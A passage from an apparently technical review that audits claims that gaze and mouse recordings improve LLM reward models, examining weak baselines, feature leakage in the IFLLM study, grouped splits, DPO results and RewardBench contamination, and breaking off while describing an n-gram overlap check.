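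The preprint also contains two gaze models that appear to have failed in training. GazeAdd with five gaze measures scored 51.9% on OASST1 with Llama 3 8B Instruct and 54.3% with Llama 3 8B. In the final version, the same two settings average 70.2% and 69.5%. When training can fail like this, comparing single runs is risky, because one bad baseline run is enough to create a large gain. The RewardBench table is the same in both versions, so its baselines are probably the single runs from the preprint.

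### What other text-only models achieve

A baseline can also be compared with other groups' text-only results, ideally from the same training data and starting model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained 40 language models as text-only reward models on HelpSteer2 data. Llama 3.1 8B reached 72.9% on RewardBench and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 83.2%. GazeReward's text-only models, built on the slightly older Llama 3 versions, scored 50.9% and 46.9% respectively. Even with gaze, they reached only 58.5% and 58.4%.

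The comparison is loose. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues trained GazeReward's models on OASST1, a different dataset from the one Ahrabian and colleagues used, which could explain part of the gap. They also do not state how they average RewardBench's four sections, which Ahrabian and colleagues weight equally. But Lopez-Cardona and colleagues attribute their low baselines to small datasets and to starting models with fewer than nine billion parameters. This explanation is hard to accept because Ahrabian and colleagues did much better with models of the same size and a dataset they also call small.

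Two further details suggest that the baselines trained badly. Nearly all 40 text-only models scored between 90% and 95% on RewardBench's chat section. GazeReward's Llama 3 8B Instruct baseline scored 46.9% overall, so if it had scored 90% on chat, it would have averaged only about 33% on the other three sections. Also, starting from the instruction-tuned model raised accuracy by 10.3 points for Ahrabian and colleagues but lowered it by 4.0 points in GazeReward.

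Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, trained text-only reward models with 1.7 billion parameters on 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs. Their average accuracy over five seeds was between 65.0% and 68.1%, depending on the training objective. The test pairs appear to come from the original HelpSteer dataset, which has four responses to each prompt and may be easier, so these results don't tell us what GazeReward's baseline should score on its own 364 pairs. But they show that a model a fifth of the size can learn a good deal about helpfulness from nearly the same training data, which makes 53% look low for an eight-billion-parameter model.

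*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports higher RewardBench scores, between 91.5% and 93.7%, for text-only reward models. They used different starting models, so their scores are not a fair target for GazeReward, though they are evidence about the quality of the data.

GazeReward's training objective may also have limited the accuracy of both models in the comparison. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which introduced the dataset, argues that training a reward model to predict the ratings, which run from 0 to 4 on five qualities, gives it more information than training on which response won. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues trained only on which response won. Judging whether gaze is worth adding would require testing it in a reward model that already uses the full ratings.

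### Equal tuning and the same starting model

The learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, is usually the setting that most needs equal tuning. The best value may differ between the two models, so tuning it for the gaze model and reusing it for the baseline could create a gain by itself. Giving both models the same number of tuning attempts avoids this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did so for their two main objectives, and Ahrabian and colleagues tried ten learning rates for each of their 40 models.

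GazeReward does reasonably well on this point. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tuned both the baseline and GazeConcat, and reused the settings for GazeAdd because a full search was too expensive. If anything, this put GazeAdd at a disadvantage. They then used one learning rate, 0.00005, for all experiments and report that it worked better for the baseline as well as for GazeConcat. (The appendix also gives the value as 0.0005, which is outside the range they searched and is probably a typing error.)

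The chosen learning rate is the highest of the four tried, so an even higher one might have been better for either model. The paper's tuning curves are all for a gaze model, so a reader cannot check whether the baseline was still improving, or had begun to overfit, at the chosen setting. The most useful addition for an auditor would be the baseline's validation accuracy at each learning rate tried.

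The baseline also needs the same starting model as the version with the added feature. Ahrabian and colleagues found that replacing a Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size improved RewardBench accuracy by 3% to 14% in relative terms. The stage of training matters as much. Llama 3.1 8B gave 72.9%, and a version that another group had fine-tuned on example answers gave 84.2%. Accuracy fell to 81.6% after further training of that version on preferences, and to 80.2% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. If a feature were tested on one version and the baseline used another, their scores could therefore differ by ten points for reasons unrelated to the feature. GazeReward avoids this mistake because each baseline uses the same starting model as the gaze versions.

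### Can a feature computed from the text help at all?

Predicted gaze is computed from the text, so by the data processing inequality it adds no information about the label beyond what the text already contains. The gaze predictor learned about reading in general from real eye movements, so its output can't show what the annotator of a particular pair was thinking.

Predicted gaze could still add usable information in Xu and colleagues' sense, which takes account of a model's limits. Write $T$ for the text, $L$ for the label and $F$ for the predicted gaze, and let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors that a limited model can implement. The usable uncertainty about the label is the lowest average loss that any of them can achieve:

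$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(L \mid T) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f(L \mid T)\big].$$

A feature adds usable information equal to $H_{\mathcal{V}}(L \mid T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(L \mid T, F)$, which can be positive even when $F$ is computed from $T$. Suppose the text consists of two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the label depends on whether their product is positive. A linear classifier given only the two numbers can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. If it is also given the product, it can classify all four correctly, although the product contains no new information.

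Whether gaze helps an eight-billion-parameter reward model in this way depends on what the model can't already do. Llama 3 8B has about 450 times as many parameters as the smaller gaze predictor, so it could almost certainly learn the same calculation. Much of the output of gaze predictors is also simple. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, averaged predicted gaze by part of speech. Verbs scored 0.27 and nouns 0.23, while words such as "the" scored 0.04 and "to" scored 0.01. Any modern language model already distinguishes these kinds of words.

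A more plausible limit is the amount of training data. A reward model that could use patterns like those in gaze might not learn them from 6,000 preference pairs, and the predictor would then supply them. If so, the gain should shrink as the training set grows or the text-only model improves. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues expect the opposite, writing that they are confident the method will scale to larger models and datasets, but they have not tested it. The smaller gain over the stronger OASST1 baseline in their final version is consistent with limited training data, but equally consistent with a useless feature and a badly trained baseline.

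### Other ways the gaze input could help

Adding gaze changes more than the content of the input, and several of the side effects could improve accuracy.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues acknowledge that their method has slightly more parameters than the baseline. The difference is probably unimportant, because the projector adds 0.53 million parameters, while both models also retrain their token embeddings, which have roughly half a billion in Llama 3.

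GazeConcat lengthens the input, which gives the reward model hundreds of extra positions at which to do calculations. It also gives the model earlier access to information about the response. This type of model processes text from left to right, and each token can draw only on earlier ones. The gaze embeddings cover both the prompt and the response and come before both, so information about the response, including its length, is available before the model processes the first word of the prompt. Placing almost any summary of the response at the front would have a similar effect. Extra length cannot fully explain the gains, however, because GazeAdd produced the largest ones on HelpSteer2 without lengthening the input.

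**Regularisation** techniques stop a model from memorising its training data. The projector uses one of them, dropout, which randomly sets some numbers to zero during training. With GazeAdd, this adds random noise to every text embedding. This noise could help a model that is overfitting to 6,000 pairs, whatever the gaze values are. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues saw overfitting at the higher learning rates, so this explanation is worth testing.

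If text-only runs fail more often than runs with gaze, average accuracy will be higher with gaze even when successful runs are equally accurate. Three seeds are too few to measure how often runs fail.

The projector would have an effect even if the gaze predictor were broken. Its layers include constant terms, so a reading time of zero for every word would still produce nonzero gaze embeddings that change during training. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report no control with shuffled features or with random numbers in place of gaze. They see it as a strength that accuracy improved with both predictors, every set of measures and both ways of adding them. Without such controls, this agreement is ambiguous, because a side effect of adding any input at all would produce it too.

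### A follow-up with six seeds

A group at KAIST, a Korean university, repeated part of the work while testing a refinement. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, start from the fact that readers take in text around the word they are looking at, and further to the right than to the left. GazeReward assigns all the reading time to the word itself. Lee and colleagues spread it over neighbouring tokens according to a bell-shaped curve. A token at distance $d$ gets a weight proportional to

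$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ has one value for tokens on the left and another for tokens on the right. The reward model learns both values during training. The weights are scaled so that the total reading time stays the same.

With Llama 3 8B on OASST1, spreading the reading times raised accuracy from 69.23% to 74.81%, averaged over six seeds. The baseline is GazeConcat with unspread reading times. Because the study has no text-only run, it can test whether one way of presenting gaze is better than another, but not whether gaze helps.

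The most informative figures are the standard deviations across seeds, which were 4.92 points for the unspread gaze model and 1.32 for the new one. A 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0.4 to 10.7 points, without accounting for the small test set. In the original GazeReward paper, the same setting had almost the same mean, 69.3%, but a standard deviation of only 0.6 over three seeds. If the true standard deviation were 4.92, three runs would agree that closely less than 2% of the time. The standard deviations for the Llama 3 8B Instruct setting differ similarly, at 0.4 points in the original and 3.88 in the follow-up.

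Lee and colleagues used a slightly different limit on input length and different hardware, which may have made training less stable. A single failed run could also be responsible. Five runs at 71.2% and one at 59.2% would give the mean and standard deviation they report. The typical gain would then be closer to 3.6 points, and the rest would come from avoiding one failure. Lee and colleagues suggest that spreading the reading times makes training more stable, because one noisy value then has less influence. Publishing the accuracy of each run would show whether a single failure lowered the mean.

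The larger spread also weakens the original claim. The follow-up's 69.23% is 3.7 points above the original text-only accuracy of 65.5%. Given the variation between seeds in both studies, the standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Comparing across laboratories is a poor substitute for running both models in the same one, which would have taken six text-only runs at KAIST.

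Lee and colleagues did run a useful comparison of different ways to spread the reading times:

| How the reading time is spread | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Not spread | 69.23% | 4.92 |
| Evenly, over one token to the left and four to the right | 70.18% | 1.15 |
| Fixed curve, four times wider on the right | 71.46% | 2.28 |
| Learned curve, same width on both sides | 74.19% | 1.86 |
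| Learned curve, separate widths | 74.81% | 1.32 |

The symmetric curve does nearly as well as the one with separate widths, and the gap of 0.6 points is smaller than its standard error of 0.9. The fixed curve, which imitates the proportions of human attention, does worse than the symmetric one. The asymmetry of human reading therefore seems to contribute little, and Lee and colleagues agree that it cannot explain the whole improvement. On HelpSteer2, the learned curve was wider on the left, the opposite of how people read English, yet average accuracy still rose from 59.48% to 62.64%, a gain within the noise. On UltraFeedback, accuracy rose from 65.65% to 74.20% with much smaller spreads, so the refinement probably does help on some datasets. Without a version that smooths random numbers, it is unclear whether the refinement works by imitating attention or by smoothing an erratic input.

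### Gaze in reinforcement learning

Galliamov and colleagues then used a gaze reward model to train language models. They rebuilt GazeReward's version with Mistral 7B and five gaze measures, then ran RLHF with three seeds. To compare the results fairly, they scored the trained models with a reward model they had not used in training.

A LLaMA model trained with gaze leveled off after 28 steps, compared with 41 for the baseline, and a Mistral model leveled off after 29, compared with 53. Final quality was about the same. The LLaMA model scored 1.19 with gaze and 1.09 without, and the Mistral model scored 1.10 with gaze and 1.21 without. The standard deviations were between 0.08 and 0.31. Galliamov and colleagues conclude that gaze mainly speeds up training.

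This is only weak support for GazeReward's accuracy claim. Galliamov and colleagues do not report the pairwise accuracy of their own reward models, with or without gaze, so their study neither repeats nor contradicts the original gains. A much more accurate reward model should usually produce a better language model, and theirs did not clearly do so. But the test may have missed an improvement, since the separate reward model ranks only 69% of human preference pairs correctly. The faster training could also have other causes, such as more widely separated reward scores. Depending on how the training method rescales rewards, these can change a language model more at each step even if the reward model ranks responses no better.

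Their second method leaves the reward model unchanged and uses gaze to divide its score among the tokens of a response. If $R$ is the score and $t_i$ the predicted reading time of token $i$, that token receives

$$r_i = R\,\frac{e^{t_i}}{\sum_j e^{t_j}}.$$

This was about as fast as the gaze reward model, taking 22 steps for LLaMA and 31 for Mistral. Chan and colleagues had already sped up training without gaze by dividing the score according to the reward model's own attention. Galliamov and colleagues did not compare their results with that method or with an even split across tokens. Much of the speed-up may therefore come from giving the language model feedback on every token, and the contribution of the predicted reading times is unmeasured.

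## Does the feature give away the label? A claim built on mouse and gaze recordings

Predicted gaze adds no information about a label beyond what the text contains. A recording of the annotator can capture reactions to a response that a text-only model could not predict, but it can also capture the annotator moving the mouse towards the button for the preferred response. Both raise test accuracy, but only the reactions would still occur in a user who has no such button. An auditor therefore needs to know when, how and from whom researchers collected a recorded feature.

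### Kinds of leakage

*Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available". *Data leakage*, a UCSB Library lesson for researchers, describes it in terms of timing, as training on information that would not be available when the model makes a prediction. An auditor of a reward model can therefore ask whether each feature's value would exist when the model has to score a response.

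Leakage is common in published research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. They also re-examined studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models were not substantively better. Their taxonomy has eight types of leakage, listed here with an example of how each could arise with a reward model.

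| Type of leakage | Example with a reward model |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers report accuracy on the pairs they trained on |
| Preprocessing before the split | Researchers copy some pairs to balance the data and then split it, so copies land on both sides |
| Feature selection before the split | Researchers keep the features that best predict the labels of all pairs, including test pairs |
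| Duplicates | The same pair is in both the training and the test data |
| Illegitimate feature | The feature stands in for the label, like a click on "left is better" |
| Temporal leakage | Researchers train on a user's later choices and test on earlier ones |
| Dependent samples | One annotator or conversation supplies both training and test pairs |
| Biased test sample | Researchers drop the pairs that annotators found hard |

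Illegitimate features are the hardest type to define. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a study that predicted high blood pressure using data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Spotting this requires knowing what the drugs are for, so Kapoor and Narayanan ask researchers to justify each feature from knowledge of the subject and do not offer a general test.

### The IFLLM study

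The claim that mouse and gaze recordings raise accuracy from 55% to 64% comes from IFLLM (Implicit Feedback for Large Language Models), a dataset that Chang and colleagues collected from 59 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker picked topics from a list of Wikipedia titles that the researchers had chosen to be familiar by name but not well known. After calibrating a webcam eye tracker, the worker spent at least 90 seconds on each topic and asked at least three questions. For about half of the data, two of four LLMs (DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) answered side by side. Below the answers, the worker had to rate their quality and mark the better one before asking the next question.

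About ten times a second, the website recorded where the mouse was, where the worker seemed to be looking, and which character of the response was at that position. Chang and colleagues turned these recordings into features, and their full list has roughly 140. Some describe how far into each response the worker got and how long the gaze or mouse stayed there. Others give the average reading position in each of 20 equal slices of time, or compare the left response with the right. Only three features, the lengths of the question and the two responses, come from the text.

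Their reward model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees. They tested it on 695 pairs with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the pairs into five parts, called folds, and tests the model on each fold after training it on the other four. The main text-only baseline is ModernBERT, a small language model.

| Model | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no training | Text | 53.0% |
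| Gemma 4 31B, no training | Text | 55.0% |
| ModernBERT base | Text | 55.5% |
| ModernBERT base | Text and 50 selected features | 59.0% |
| Random forest | All features | 60.7% |
| Random forest | Selected features without mouse | 60.9% |
| Random forest | Selected features without gaze | 62.7% |
| Random forest | 50 selected features | 64.2% |

A weak baseline is less likely to explain the gain here than in GazeReward. A larger ModernBERT and a 1.7-billion-parameter model also scored about 55% after training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far more capable model, did no better. Chang and colleagues point out that widely used LLMs rarely make mistakes obvious to someone new to a topic, which leaves little in the text to predict the choice from. However, they do not report the accuracy of always picking the side that workers chose more often. If workers preferred one side in 54% of pairs, this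 rule would do almost as well as the text-only models.

Chance is also unlikely to explain the whole gain of 8.7 points, which is 3.3 standard errors if we treat the 695 pairs as independent and the two accuracies as coming from separate test sets. The printed standard errors need checking, though. They are identical for the forests with and without gaze features on each of the table's three measures, probably because someone copied a row.

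### Choosing features before splitting the data

Chang and colleagues chose the 50 features by fitting a forest to all the data and keeping the features with the highest weights. They then cross-validated a new forest on those features. Every test pair had therefore influenced which features the new forest used to predict that pair's label.

A standard textbook simulation shows how much this can inflate measured accuracy. It has 50 cases in two equal classes and 5,000 features of random noise, so no classifier can have a true error rate below 50%. The analyst picks the 100 features that correlate best with the class across all 50 cases, then cross-validates a simple classifier that uses only those features, and gets an average error of 3%. Some of the 5,000 features match the labels by chance, and the chosen ones also match the labels of the test cases because the analyst used those cases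 to select them. In a random test group of ten cases, the chosen features have an average correlation of about 0.28 with the labels. If the analyst instead chooses features separately for each fold, using only its training cases, the average correlation in the test group is about zero. The Stanford course notes *K-fold cross-validation* give the general rule that an analyst must cross-validate every step that uses the data, including the choice of variables.

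IFLLM has more pairs and far fewer features, so the damage should be smaller, but it need not be negligible. Suppose all 140 features were independent noise, and a simple linear classifier used the 50 that best matched the labels of all 695 pairs. For each chosen feature, let $z$ be the difference between its averages in the two classes, divided by the standard error of that difference. For pure noise, the average of $z^2$ is 1. Among the best 50 of 140 it is about 2.35, and the excess of 1.35 carries over to the test folds. With $n$ pairs and $k$ chosen features, the accuracy that five-fold cross-validation would report is approximately

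$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{4k\,(\overline{z^2}-1)/n}{\sqrt{k\,(4\overline{z^2}+1)/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $k = 50$ and $n = 695$, this comes to 59%, for features that predict nothing. The real figure for IFLLM must be lower, since many of its features measure nearly the same thing, which leaves fewer independent chances for a lucky match. A forest also selects features differently from this calculation. But a bias of a few points is entirely possible, and a few points matter when the whole gain is nine.

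The forest with all features avoids this problem and scored 60.7%, 5.2 points above the text-only ModernBERT. Selecting features added another 3.4 points, which could come from leakage, from removing useless inputs, or from both. Repeating the selection within each fold would show how much of the 3.4 points is real.

### A change of model as well as features

The jump from 55% to 64% also involves a change of model. The 55% comes from ModernBERT, a language model trained on the text of about 556 pairs in each fold, and the 64% comes from a random forest that does not take the responses as input. When Chang and colleagues kept ModernBERT and added the selected features to its input, accuracy rose by 3.5 points, from 55.5% to 59.0%. This may underestimate what the features can contribute, because they were added as written names and numbers, which a small language model could easily fail to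 use. It is still the only comparison on these 695 pairs between a text-only model and the same model with recorded features added.

Chang and colleagues do not report results for a forest trained on only the three text features. They do report that the response lengths have much smaller weights in their forest than the mouse and gaze features. These weights don't show how well length would predict on its own, because the forest can get similar information from other features. One of these is the furthest character reached, which they describe as an effective response length. They also found that the mouse follows the gaze closely only in medium and long responses, which workers had to scroll, so the mouse features may partly measure length. The data and code are public, and training a forest on three numbers takes seconds, so an auditor could run this test.

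### Recordings of the decision itself

Timing is a harder problem, because a person's behaviour starts to reveal a choice before they report it. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) measured this with a laboratory eye tracker in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*. Thirty people each saw 60 prompts with two AI-generated images and pressed an arrow key to choose the better image. Each choice took 11 seconds on average, and for most of that time they divided their gaze evenly between the images. About one second before the key press, their gaze began to shift towards the image they were about to choose, a pattern psychologists call the gaze cascade. At the key press, they were looking at that image about 80% of the time.

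A classifier that used only the location of the last fixation (where the eyes last paused) predicted the choice with 76% accuracy. A classifier that used all 23 gaze features reached 75.1%, which fell to 67.6% when the last fixation was left out. The location of the first fixation did not help predict the choice.

Papadopoulos and colleagues interpret the 67.6% as a sign that people look more at the chosen image throughout the trial. But even without the location of the last fixation, other features, such as total viewing time, still include the final second. People looked at the chosen image for 0.17 seconds longer than the other (2.30 against 2.13). If the share of gaze on the chosen image rises steadily from 50% to 80% during the final second, that second alone can produce a difference of up to 0.3 seconds. The chosen image also received one more fixation on average (10.7 against 9.7).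 Since the last fixation landed on the chosen image 76% of the time, it accounts for about half of that difference. Most of the remaining accuracy could therefore still come from the end of the trial, which would fit the even division of gaze before it.

Researchers could settle the question by recomputing every feature from recordings cut off at a fixed time before the decision, such as 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 seconds, and reporting accuracy for each cut-off. If most of the gain disappears with a one-second cut-off, the feature mainly detects a decision that the person is about to report. If the gain survives a four-second cut-off, the feature contains information about how the person was reacting to the options.

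IFLLM has no such cut-off. Many of its features come in a "reviewing" version, which leaves out the periods when the worker was marking a preference or typing the next question, and a "total" version, which covers the whole recording. Workers had to mark their preference before asking the next question, so the total version includes behaviour during and after the decision. The rating controls were below the responses, and a worker moving towards them might well have left the mouse over the preferred response. The reviewing version is safer, but the software had to estimate when those periods began and ended, and a gaze cascade just before the rating would still count as reviewing.

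Of the 20 time slices, Chang and colleagues kept mostly those from the beginning and the end of the recording. This is a small clue that the features may give away the label, because a decision would be visible at the end. But readers who liked a response may simply have finished it, which is how Chang and colleagues explain why the furthest character reached is useful. Rerunning the forest with only reviewing features, and with several cut-offs before the rating began, would help separate these explanations.

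The right cut-off depends on the intended use. Chang and colleagues hope to learn preferences from ordinary chats, where users rarely rate anything. Users in those chats still read the response and type a follow-up question, so features from these periods are legitimate for that purpose, even though the typing comes after the label in IFLLM. Features from the rating period are not legitimate, because an ordinary chat has no rating.

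Showing responses one at a time can keep much of the decision out of the recording. In Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), *OASST-ETC Dataset*, 24 people read pairs of responses from OASST1 in a laboratory. They read and rated each response separately before choosing between the two. The recording for the first response cannot reflect a comparison with the second, which the reader had not yet seen. It can still reflect the rating the reader was about to give, and gaze on the second response may reflect the choice as the reader forms it. IFLLM presents responses side by side, which mixes reading and comparing from the start.

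Accuracy measured on OASST-ETC would probably overstate how well gaze predicts preferences between ordinary responses. To build its 360 pairs, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues picked the two most contrasting responses to each prompt. This makes sense for testing whether reading patterns differ at all, but it leaves out close calls. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the same problem in a study of autism diagnosis that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

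A recording that reveals the label does no harm when developers use it only to judge how reliable the label is, because they already have the label at that point. In the image study, people who were unsure of their choice switched between the images more often. The number of switches distinguished high-confidence choices from the rest with 66.1% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for always guessing "not high". Developers could give uncertain labels less weight in training, and the finished reward model would not need gaze data.

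### The same people and conversations on both sides

A random split puts pairs from the same person in both the training and test data. Kapoor and Narayanan count this as leakage unless the claim is about people already in the training data. They cite a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images, where the training and test sets contained different images of the same patients. The model was built for use on new patients, and its test accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would work on them.

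Chang and colleagues do not say that they kept each worker or each conversation within one fold. This could matter a lot for IFLLM, where 27 people completed 80% of the tasks. They also call the 695 pairs "tasks" in one place and "queries" in another, so the number of conversations the pairs come from is unclear. If the pairs are queries, they come from at most about 230 conversations, because each task required at least three queries.

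The same two LLMs answered every question in a conversation, so a worker who preferred the left response to the first question would probably prefer the left response to the next question more often than not. With three pairs per conversation and random assignment to five folds, 96% of test pairs would have at least one pair from the same conversation in the training data. If workers chose the same side again 65% of the time, a model that only recognised the conversation and repeated the earlier choice would be right on about 65% of those pairs, which is as accurate as the best forest.

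A forest is unlikely to recognise conversations that reliably, but some features could help. For example, the share of time that the worker's head was inside a box on the webcam image has no obvious connection to the quality of a response, but it probably stays similar throughout a session and differs between people. Mouse habits may do the same. However, when Chang and colleagues added the identities of the five most active users, these features either went unused or lowered accuracy. This is some evidence that identifying the worker did little to improve the forest's accuracy, but it doesn't rule out an advantage from recognising conversations.

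The remedy is a grouped split, in which all the pairs from one person go into the same fold. Papadopoulos and colleagues split their data this way, so their 76% applies to people who were not in the training data. Their participants saw overlapping sets of images, which hardly matters for a classifier that receives only gaze. If the classifier also received the images, researchers would need to keep each image pair from appearing in both training and test data. The same applies to OASST-ETC, where three people could read the same prompt. If a reward model combines their gaze with the text, the prompts used to test it should not appear in its training data with another reader's gaze.

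### Training language models with the predictions

Chang and colleagues also tested whether their reward models could improve LLMs, and this test partly avoids the problems with the accuracy figures. They used each reward model's cross-validated predictions for the pairs as preference labels. They then trained eight small LLMs on these labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen responses more probable and rejected ones less probable. The variant they used gives more weight to pairs on which the reward model is confident. To compare each LLM before and after DPO, GPT-4.1 mini scored its responses to 300 test questions from 1 to 10.

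| Source of preference labels | Pairwise accuracy | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | 100% by definition | +0.11 |
| ModernBERT, text only | 55.5% | +0.12 |
| ModernBERT, text and selected features | 59.0% | +0.20 |
| Forest without mouse | 60.9% | +0.11 |
| Forest without gaze | 62.7% | +0.35 |
| Forest with all selected features | 64.2% | +0.19 |

The most accurate reward model, the forest with gaze, did not produce the largest improvement from DPO. Its improvement was 0.07 points larger than the text-only model's, less than one standard error, and it did better on only four of the eight LLMs. The forest without gaze gained 0.22 points more than the text-only model, almost three standard errors, and did better on six of the eight. The study's abstract reports that accuracy rose from 55% to 64% and that the improvement from DPO nearly tripled, but the accuracy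 is from the forest with gaze and the improvement is from the forest without it.

The workers' own choices did no better than a text-only model that was barely above chance. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of confidence values, which forced them to use ordinary DPO for those labels. That is plausible, but it means the row tests a different training method. If the mouse features helped only by leaking the workers' choices, they should not have produced a larger improvement than the choices themselves. The result for the forest without gaze is therefore the best evidence in the study that mouse movements contain useful information. They may show which preferences were strong, as the switches between images did in the gaze study.

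The evidence is still thin. The standard errors describe variation between test responses, and the study reports no repeated training runs with different seeds. The eight LLMs answered the same 300 questions, so their results are not independent. A fairer test would attach the forest's confidence values to the workers' choices and train with the same variant of DPO. If the improvement rose to 0.35, the mouse recordings would be valuable because they measure how strong a preference was.

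In a small human evaluation, two workers rated each of Llama 3.2 3B's responses to 30 questions. Their overall ratings rose by 0.38 points after DPO with the forest that includes gaze. With the text-only reward model, the ratings fell by 0.41 according to one table and by 0.05 according to another. The 0.41 figure is probably misplaced, because it matches the result of a separate side-by-side comparison. When GPT-4.1 mini scored responses to the same 30 questions, the overall scores rose by 0.47 with either reward model.

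### What exists when the reward model scores a response

In RLHF, a reward model may have to score thousands of new responses in every round of training. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model could score each new batch only after developers had shown it to users. They avoided this problem for DPO by using the model's predictions to label existing pairs, which already had recordings. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues note that gaze data is generally unavailable once a model is in use, which is a major reason researchers turned to predicted gaze. Another option is to train a model on recordings and text together so that it later needs only the text.

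Developers can also treat behaviour as a substitute for the label, so that the finished reward model reads only text. The feature then cannot leak at test time, but the reward model will learn any bias in the behaviour. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, analyse the case of users who copy a response. They write $Y^*$ for whether the user likes the response, $T$ for whether the user is inclined to act on it, and $Y$ for whether a copy occurs, each equal to 1 or 0:

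$$Y = Y^* \cdot T.$$

A user who doesn't copy a response may have disliked it, or may have liked it and had no reason to copy it. The inclination to copy also varies by type of question. Suppose users like 60% of factual answers and 60% of casual replies, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the casual replies they like. They will copy 30% of factual answers and 3% of casual replies. A reward model trained to treat every uncopied response as a failure will predict that factual answers are ten times as likely to be good. Wang and colleagues correct for this by estimating liking and the inclination to copy separately.

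Their experiments also show how easily a simulated feature can reveal the label. They generated the copies from known ratings in existing datasets, so that a copy occurred only if the response was good. They used the copies only for training and left the test set unchanged, which is sound. If a reward model received the same simulated copies as an input feature at test time, every copied response would be certain to be good. Real users also copy bad answers, perhaps to correct them or complain about them. An auditor who sees a large gain from simulated behaviour should check whether the simulation used the test labels.

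### Identity, source and text written after the label

The timing rule also applies to features that involve no recording. An annotator's identity is available at scoring time if the reward model serves known users, as in a personal assistant, but not if it serves strangers. A grouped split is the wrong test for a personal assistant, because the model can't learn anything about an annotator who never appears in training. Researchers should instead train on each user's earlier choices and test on later ones. Otherwise the model trains on choices made after the ones it is tested on, which Kapoor and Narayanan call temporal leakage.

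The name of the model that wrote a response is usually known, so it passes the test of availability, but it can still act as a proxy for the label. If a dataset's builders took every chosen response from one strong model and every rejected response from a weak one, the model's name would predict the label perfectly. The simplest check is to measure accuracy on pairs whose responses both come from the same model, since the name can't help there. In IFLLM, the source LLM's name also went unused or lowered accuracy, which gives no reason to suspect it there. However, Chang and colleagues judged this on the same pairs they later reported results on.

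Auditors need to check whether the writer of a reference, rubric or critique knew which response was chosen. Suppose two responses suggest a week of dinners and the chosen one includes a shopping list. A rubric writer who has seen only the prompt might or might not ask for a shopping list, but one who knows which response won can notice the difference and add "includes a shopping list". The reward model then only has to match the rubric to the response, so its accuracy partly measures the writer's knowledge of the answer. A reference answer leaks the label in the same way if someone made it by editing the chosen response, because it will resemble that response more closely than the other.

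Filtering can leak the label even when the writer never sees it. Keeping only the rubrics that lead to the human choice, as OpenRubrics does, is a reasonable way to clean training data, but on test pairs it would be disastrous. Imagine rubrics so poor that each one picks the winner by a coin toss. If researchers generate up to $m$ rubrics for each test pair and stop at the first that agrees with the label, the expected accuracy is

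$$1 - \left(\tfrac12\right)^m,$$

which is 75% for two attempts and 87.5% for three. If they also discard the pairs for which no rubric agreed, accuracy is 100%.

Papers often describe how they generated such text for training but say little about the test set. An auditor should look for the exact instructions given to the person or language model that wrote the test rubrics or critiques, and for any filter applied afterwards. If the instructions include the label, the researchers can generate the text again without it and report the new accuracy. If the text came with the dataset and nobody knows how it was written, a new writer who sees only the prompt can replace it on a few hundred test pairs. Any gain that remains cannot come from the writer knowing which response won.

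## Were the test items in the training data?

An added feature can be free of leakage and still look better than it is if one of the models in the experiment was trained on the test pairs. This contamination inflates accuracy, but it inflates the gain only if it helps the reward model with the added feature more than it helps the text-only baseline. An auditor therefore needs to know which models were trained on which test pairs.

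### How test items reach a reward model

Benchmarks and training sets often draw on the same public sources. Some RewardBench prompts come from LLMBar, a test of instruction following, and some of LLMBar's prompts come from Alpaca, a popular training set. A developer can therefore train on some RewardBench prompts without using RewardBench itself.

Test items can also enter the training data less obviously, through synthetic data. Magpie, a method for producing training data, gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model fills in a likely prompt and then answers it. A model that has memorised real prompts can reproduce them instead of writing new ones. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, Nathan Lambert reports finding RewardBench prompts in Magpie data from Llama 3.1 405B, and he suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of them.

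The base model that the reward model starts from may also have been trained on test material. RewardBench's coding pairs use problems from HumanEval, a programming test public since 2021. A base model that has memorised HumanEval's reference solutions can identify correct code in a pair without having been trained on the pair or its label.

The effect on measured accuracy depends on which parts of a test item were in the training data. A copy of the whole pair with its label always reveals which response people preferred, a correct solution often does, and the prompt alone does not.

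### An n-gram overlap check

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. Lambert's script looks for n-grams that a test prompt shares with a training prompt:

1. It collects the RewardBench prompts and the first user message of every training pair. It ignores the responses.
2. It converts the text to lower case and drops punctuation and one-letter words.
3. It lists every run of 7 to 13 words in each prompt.
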